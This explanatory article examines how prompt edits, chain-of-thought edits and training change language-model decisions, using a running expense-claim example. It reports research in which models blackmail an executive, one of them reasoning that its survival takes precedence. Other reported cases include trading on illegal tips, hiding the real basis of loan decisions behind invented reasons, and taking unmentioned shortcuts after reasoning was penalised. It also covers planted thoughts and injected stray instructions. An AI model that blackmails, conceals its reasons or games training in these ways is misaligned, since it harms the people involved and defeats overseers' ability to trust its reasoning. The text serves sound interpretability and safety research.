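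A 2026 follow-up, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models with 100 runs per condition. The table shows how often six of them resorted to blackmail with and without a safety instruction.

| Model | No instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
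| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

The instruction nearly stopped the behavior in two of these models but had no visible effect on DeepSeek Chat, where the two-point difference is well within chance. Its effect also varied with the type of harm. DeepSeek V4 Pro's blackmail rate fell by only about a third, but its rate of leaking secrets fell from 54% to 12%. An operator can't assume an instruction that works on one model or task will work on another.

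The newest Claude and GPT models in that study blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, with or without instructions. Anthropic reports that it changed its safety training substantially after Claude 4, so the 96% rate no longer applies to its current models. Recognising the test may also have contributed to the low rates, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's response identified the scenario as a test.

### When trivial rewording changes the behaviour

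A direct order sometimes changes nothing, but other testers report that changing a name can alter what a model does. In their scenario, a model manages investments for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. They wrote 36 variations and ran each one 300 times on seven models.

Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip 43% of the time when its company was called Meridian Partners and 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Each name was tested in 300 runs, so chance can't plausibly explain the 45-point gap. Repeating the original prompt in six batches of 300 runs also produced far less variation than the edits did.

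Some of the other variations were less trivial. One complete rewrite changed the names, the size of the loss and the wording of the tip, and turned a surprise merger into a major acquisition, and any of these changes could have affected the decision. Changing the company names gives better evidence because little else changed.

Three of the seven models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B) refused to trade on the tip under every variation. Wording could still affect them. If rewording raised the chance of illegal trading from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 300 runs would almost certainly still include no illegal trades. Rewording has the most visible effect when a model is about equally likely to give either answer.

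Rewording a prompt can also change the form of a response without changing the decision in it. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON. They wrote four versions of the prompt with the same requirements and ran each three times.

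Llama-3-8B returned usable JSON 95% of the time with the original prompt, but 15%, 28% and 96% of the time with the three paraphrases. Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98% with all four prompts. The categories the models chose were mostly stable, and for Llama, agreement between versions was often above 90%. Some of the broken JSON may come from the 150-token limit on responses, because a model that starts with an explanation could reach the limit before finishing the JSON.

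A third group tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models, in tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery, and found much less of a pattern. Most kinds had inconsistent effects, although presenting a question as hypothetical made models more likely to flatter the user. The group ran each reworded prompt only four times and used only two or three starting prompts per test, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

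So if "give weight to missing receipts" lowers approvals of the taxi claim by ten points, the operator should check that changing the company's name doesn't do the same.

### How ordinary iteration misleads

Suppose the model approves the taxi claim 90% of the time and the operator wants a rejection. The operator makes an edit, runs the model once, and tries another edit if the model still approves. Even if none of the edits has any effect, each run has a 10% chance of producing a rejection, so there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that an edit will seem to have worked within ten tries.

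Testing an edit with a single run can also make it look ineffective when it works. If an edit raised the chance of rejection from 10% to 40%, the model would still approve 60% of the time. An operator who saw one of those approvals would probably discard the edit, and might remember it as an instruction that the model discussed and then ignored.

People also tend to remember and publish the surprising cases. The programmer with the rereading script writes that Claude usually read the file, but the post is about the one conversation where it didn't. Without a count of the ordinary conversations, we can't estimate how common the shortcut is.

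Another problem is changing several things at once. After discovering the partial readings, the programmer told Claude not to shorten them, explained the purpose of the instruction, and asked it to grade its own compliance. That is a sensible way to get the file read, but if Claude now reads all of it, nobody will know which change was responsible. The R1 team's first set of edits has the same problem, although the team did check that parts of the set worked less well alone.

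### Testing one edit

A proper test of the receipts instruction doesn't need access to the model's internals:

1. Before running anything, write down which verdict the edit should change, and on which claims.
2. Keep the model version and settings fixed, and change only one line.
3. Write a control version with an irrelevant line of the same length, and two or three rewordings of the real edit.
4. Include one claim whose verdict the edit must change and one whose verdict it must not.
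5. Start every run afresh, and mix the order of the versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 90% to 60%, use about 32 runs per version. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 200.
6. Record the verdict separately from whether the reasoning mentions receipts.
7. Try the best version on new claims, and keep a record of the edits that failed.

If all the rewordings lower approvals and the irrelevant line doesn't, the model is probably responding to the instruction's meaning. If approvals don't change, the instruction may still influence the model but be outweighed by stronger reasons.

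The team that tested R1 found an example of this with Kimi K2.5. They asked the model to improve an email to investors and let it discover that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor a population. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, which could be chance. But after the team removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

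The operator should therefore also run the test on the taxi claim without its card statement.

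## Steering a model by changing its reasoning

If adding a line to the prompt doesn't change the model's answer, the operator can try editing the reasoning instead. This is possible with open models because whoever runs them controls all the text the model continues from, including its reasoning. The operator can replace a sentence, add one, or keep the reasoning unchanged and edit the prompt above it.

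### Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt

A frozen-trace test keeps the old reasoning and changes the prompt, as Paul and colleagues did with the Vulcan and Neptune questions. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, applies this test to loan decisions. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen-2.5-7B, a small chat model, to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. The trained model followed this rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 44% of its responses, usually while restating the application, but never cited it as a factor in its decision.

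The model gave other reasons instead. One applicant, a 65-year-old administrator, spent $1,090 more a year than he earned. When the application described him as Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and approved the loan. When it described him as American, the model wrote that the same shortfall could indicate financial strain and rejected the loan.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had based its recommendations directly on the nationality in the prompt, nearly all of them would have changed. By the formulas in the first section, nationality had a direct effect of about 15 percentage points and a mediated effect of about 85 points, assuming the two nationalities gave similar results.

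That looks like good evidence that the reasoning produces the answer, but a commenter on the write-up offered another explanation. The nationality may determine the model's decision before it writes anything. The model may then write reasoning that justifies the decision and take its answer from that reasoning, because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. One of the researchers agreed. In that case, changing the nationality while keeping the reasoning would leave the answer the same, even though the reasoning was written to justify a decision already made.

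The commenter also predicted that the model would rely less on its reasoning if it trained for longer, since the word in the prompt is always a reliable guide and the excuses sometimes might not be. If so, the 85% figure applies only to the stage of training at which it was measured.

The researcher ran two more versions of the experiment. In the first, the model could add to the old reasoning before answering, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. In one case, the old reasoning called the applicant's finances precarious, but the model added that the income was relatively high and approved the loan. In the second, the researcher deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, and only 37% stayed the same. With none of the old reasoning, almost every recommendation would have changed, so even the first half considerably influenced the recommendations.

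*Thought Branches* reports the reverse swap, which keeps reasoning written under a hint but removes the hint. The researchers gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model exam questions with a note saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the note swayed the model and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the note. They then put the reasoning after the question without the note, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each length.

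The more of the reasoning the researchers pasted in, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, so the hint seems to have made it less likely to reconsider its reasoning. But the researchers had chosen reasoning that ended in the professor's answer, and reasoning that reached the same answer without any hint might also have led the model to it.

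The operator can't tell from either swap whether the expenses model based its verdict on the missing receipt or justified a verdict it had already reached, because in both cases the verdict would reach the final answer through the reasoning.

### Reasoning that already contains the answer

Frozen reasoning usually includes a conclusion, and the model may simply copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting errors into the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points.

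Garcia also left the steps correct and wrote a wrong answer line beneath them. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, did so in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. Copying the last line therefore seems to occur mainly in small models.

Garcia's probes, applied while models were generating their reasoning, showed that the answer was determined early in fewer than 5% of cases. This suggests that the steps can matter despite the results above. A model can depend on the steps while generating them but not use them once there is a conclusion to copy. The main experiments used solutions from the test set, so they show how a model reads finished reasoning, which may differ from how it uses its own.

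The loan model had 7 billion parameters, and copying was common at that size. Its reasoning also tended to end with something close to a verdict, such as a remark that the applicant might struggle to repay. Some of the 85% probably came from those last sentences. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes, they partly avoided this problem by letting the model continue from the mistake and write its own conclusion.

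For the taxi claim, the operator should delete "the claim should be approved" from the old reasoning before putting that reasoning under the new prompt. Otherwise, the test may show only that the model can repeat an answer it was given.

### Removing the reasoning from the activations

Another way to test the reasoning is to leave the text in place and change the model's activations. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with and without written reasoning. They took the activations from the run without reasoning and copied them over the activations at the reasoning tokens in the other run. They then measured how far the log-probability of a set answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning. If R is the fall from replacing the reasoning and C is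 the fall from the control, the influence of the reasoning is:

influence = max(0, R − C) / (R + C)

Both falls count as zero if the answer becomes more likely. If R is 0.9 and C is 0.3, the influence is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5.

Both question-answering items scored 0. The three arithmetic items scored 0, 0.08 and 0.13, and the three logic items scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the reasoning, especially when the model only has to recall something.

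The ordering fits the evidence from probes and early answering, but the scores are weak evidence because the tokens outside the reasoning include the question, which the model needs. If replacing the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 2 and replacing parts of the question lowers it by 3, the influence score is 0, even though replacing the reasoning made the answer about seven times less likely.

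There were also only eight items, and the set answers were very improbable even before the researchers replaced anything. The most likely one had a probability of about 1 in 220,000. That may only mean that the answers were long or oddly worded, but it makes small changes in their probability hard to interpret.

### When the model notices the edit

A model may also detect a change to its reasoning and work around it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed series of steps. They altered a digit in one step and checked whether the next number the model wrote changed to match. The number matched the change 39.3% of the time on average.

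In one of the last steps, the model only had to copy the sum it had just written. When Kang and colleagues altered that sum, the model copied the altered version about half the time and wrote the original the other half. They conclude that when it wrote the original, it had already determined the answer independently of its reasoning. But it could instead have redone the last addition, since the two numbers being added were still in the text.

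When they let the model continue freely, it usually repaired the damage. The researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73% |
| Ignored the error and gave the right sum anyway | 13% |
| Added a step that made the error part of a correct calculation | 10% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong sum | 3% |

The third kind is the strangest. In one example, the model was adding 252 and 175, and the edit made it add 500 instead of 100. It continued "252 + 500 - 325" and reached the correct answer, 427. This is such an unusual way to add the two numbers that it looks as if the model had already computed the answer when it subtracted 325.

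Kang and colleagues then made the same change inside the network instead of in the text. The model followed the altered number most often when they changed the activations in the middle layers. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, and that a change in the middle layers comes too late for the model to bypass it. So a reasoning step may have affected the original answer even when editing its text appears to make no difference.

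Recovery is common in other models too. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that nine open reasoning models mostly returned to the right answer after a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage was inserted into their reasoning. Edits near the start did more harm than later ones, and larger models generally recovered better. Recovery could also lengthen the reasoning, which more than tripled after some kinds of noise.

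Accuracy fell even when another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues think help models catch their own errors.

The study included only problems that all nine models could already solve, so a model could recalculate the answer if its reasoning went wrong. The taxi claim gives a model nothing to recalculate, so the model's reasoning may be easier to steer.

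### Planting a thought

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* supports this with questions that have no single right answer. The researchers asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions where one item, Einstein in this example, almost always appears in the answer. They then added a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, a method they call Thought Injection.

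Some of these hints gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Each model answered each question 100 times with each kind of hint and 100 times without a hint, which produced 45,000 lists in total. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out, and counted how many gave the planted reason.

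| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The plausible hints affected R1 less than the other models. The models' explanations usually left out the real cause. For example, if a model dropped Einstein because of the hint, its explanation might cite a variety of fields instead.

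Some of the low admission rates may come from how the researchers asked. The results cover all 30,000 lists with a hint, including those that still contained the item, where asking why it was missing made no sense. If R1 never admitted to a hint it hadn't followed, it admitted to the plausible hints in about 63% of the lists where it followed them. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme hints only from 5% to 7%, so R1 did conceal them.

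The planted sentences also included instructions on what to answer. "NO Einstein" is an instruction with a reason attached, and a model could follow it without using the reason. The experiment therefore shows that a conclusion planted in the reasoning can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that a planted consideration, such as a remark that receipts matter, would do the same.

In a case study with R1, researchers placed the same text in the user's message, the system prompt (the operator's part of the prompt), or the model's reasoning. The text told R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents and described this as the model's own decision. R1 omitted Lincoln in all three cases. When the text was in the user's message, R1 said that the user had asked for the omission. When it was in the system prompt, R1's reasoning attributed it to the assistant's private notes.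 R1 treated the decision as its own only when the text was in its reasoning. In the last two cases, it gave the user a different explanation. A blunt enough order seems to work from the prompt too, at least in this example.

### The same words in the prompt and in the reasoning

Most instructions are less blunt, and their position can matter. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares a reminder in the prompt with nearly the same words at the start of the reasoning. If the user wants an itinerary without commas, the reminder is "Ensure the answer does not use any commas" and the inserted thought is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

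On IFEval, the set of prompts with checkable rules that Li and colleagues also used, the inserted thought raised compliance by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt in four models. The model that gained the most, a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, did only 1.9 points better with the inserted thought than with a reminder, so much of the benefit probably came from simply repeating the rule.

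The differences were larger on SEP, a test where the material given to the model contains a stray instruction it should ignore. An instruction hidden in the employee's note on an expense claim would be a similar case. The table shows the percentage of stray instructions each model ignored.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Thought in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
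| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

Used alone, the inserted thought worked better than the reminder in two models, equally well in one, and worse in QwQ-32B. Using both worked best in every model. So adding an instruction to the reasoning as well as the prompt is useful, but putting it only in the reasoning isn't always better than putting it only in the prompt.

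Words inserted into the reasoning may change an answer when the same words in the prompt don't, because they are already a step in the reasoning. The model must detect an instruction in the prompt, interpret it, weigh its authority and turn it into a reasoning step. An inserted thought skips most of these stages. A prompt instruction can also fail after reaching the reasoning, as when GPT-5.5 wrote that it needed to comply with the rule about capital letters but didn't.

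It is also closer to the text the model is writing. The researchers found that later parts of the reasoning attended mainly to earlier parts and much less to the prompt. Attention is only indirect evidence of influence, but the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that models attended less to a rule after reasoning at length.

Another possibility is that the model follows the inserted words because it treats them as its own. The evidence is mixed. R1 adopted the Lincoln decision as its own, but changing the inserted thought from "I" to "you" made little difference in a safety test. Timing mattered more in that test, where thoughts inserted in the middle or near the end of the reasoning had less effect than thoughts inserted at the start.

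### Inserting, replacing and resampling

Another group of researchers compared three ways of intervening while a model reasons. In random insertion, they add a prepared sentence at random points, on average once in every tenth of the reasoning. In targeted substitution, they replace a telltale phrase with the prepared sentence when the phrase appears. In resampling, they instead have the model rewrite the passage containing that phrase, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appears.

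Two of their settings resemble tests in the previous section. In the blackmail scenario, the telltale words included "leverage" and "pressure". In a setting where the model could cheat on a task (reward hacking), the telltale words included "cheat" and the name of a file that held the expected outputs.

Random insertion worked better than targeted substitution against blackmail. Targeted substitution worked best against cheating, perhaps because the name of that file is a good sign of what the model is about to do. Resampling didn't help in either setting, even when the researchers allowed more rewrites. They also searched for a good steering sentence to add to the prompt, and found that editing the reasoning generally improved on the prompt alone.

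Resampling may have failed because it removes a word without removing whatever led the model to write it. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely ways to continue its reasoning. In 60 of them it uses the word "leverage" and blackmails the executive, in 36 it blackmails him without using the word, and in 4 it does neither. Rejecting every continuation that uses the word leaves 40, of which 36 still end in blackmail. The blackmail rate falls only from 96% to 90%, and the reasoning looks more innocent.

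*Thought Branches* reports nearly the opposite result for the same blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail barely changed how often the models did it, and sentences taken from other models or other runs also had almost no effect. Resampling had a much larger effect, and for some kinds of sentence it eliminated blackmail.

The two groups used resampling differently, which could explain much of the conflict. *Thought Branches* generated many candidate sentences and kept those that expressed a chosen meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In the example with 100 continuations, this is like picking the 4 where the model decides against blackmail. The other group only rejected a word and accepted whatever the model generated next. The sentences that group inserted also recurred throughout the reasoning, so a model that dismissed one would soon encounter another.

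*Thought Branches* also gives a good reason not to judge an edit by its effect on the reasoning. The researchers checked the text around each inserted sentence for a change of plan. In the blackmail scenario, they found one after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. The two methods look about equally good by that measure, but only the resampled sentences changed the final behaviour much.

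Removing even a model's stated motive can have little effect on its decision. Some of the reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers could remove these after a few rewrites, but the final decision hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect on it. If the expenses model behaves similarly, deleting its remark that the missing receipt counts against the claim might change nothing, while deleting the sentence that settles on the card statement could change the verdict.

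### Training the model to write something else

Developers can also change a model's reasoning by rewarding or penalising it during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

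*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during training. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run.

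The 61% drop in words about shortcuts overstates the fall in how many shortcuts the model mentioned, and it doesn't show the rise in those it left out. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at first and 80 later, a fall of only a tenth, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. The model may mostly have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A developer who counted words about shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working while the model took more shortcuts than before.

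Training can also change what a model acknowledges even when its reasoning isn't penalized. In *Do models say what they learn?*, the researchers trained the loan model on other rules, based on features such as age or occupation, and rewarded only the format and the decision. After training, the model cited the rule's feature more often if citing it had tended to go with correct decisions before training, and less often if citing it had tended to go with wrong ones. In either case, the feature came to control nearly all the model's decisions.

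An operator who trained the expenses model to discuss receipts could have the same problem. Rewarding the model for mentioning receipts would teach it to write about them, which it can do without changing its verdicts. Such a reward may be especially easy to earn for models that can keep their reasoning to a prescribed style, as GPT-6 Astra often could in the CoT-Control tests.

### Measuring whether the answer moves

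To compare these methods on the taxi claim, the operator needs two versions of the file, one with a receipt and one without. A good intervention should lower approvals for the version without a receipt and leave approvals for the other unchanged. The results below are invented, with 100 runs for each combination of method and version.

| Change | Reasoning mentions a missing receipt (file without receipt) | Approved without receipt | Approved with receipt |
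|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 90 | 99 |
| "Give weight to missing receipts" in the prompt | 95 | 86 | 99 |
| "I should give weight to missing receipts" in the reasoning | 100 | 60 | 98 |
| An irrelevant sentence in the reasoning | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| "I should reject this claim" in the reasoning | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The instruction in the prompt changes what the model writes much more than what it decides. Mentions of the missing receipt rise from 25 to 95, but approvals fall by only four, which could be chance. Putting the same words in the reasoning cuts approvals by 30. The 100 mentions in that row are uninformative because the operator wrote them. Inserting an irrelevant sentence has no effect, so the drop comes from what the inserted sentence says, not from the interruption.

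Telling the model to reject the claim has the largest effect on the verdict, but it also makes the model reject most claims that have a receipt. The operator wants the receipt to affect the verdict, and the gap between the two approval columns measures how much it does. The gap is 9 runs with no change, 13 with the instruction in the prompt, 38 with the same words in the reasoning, and 20 with the order to reject.
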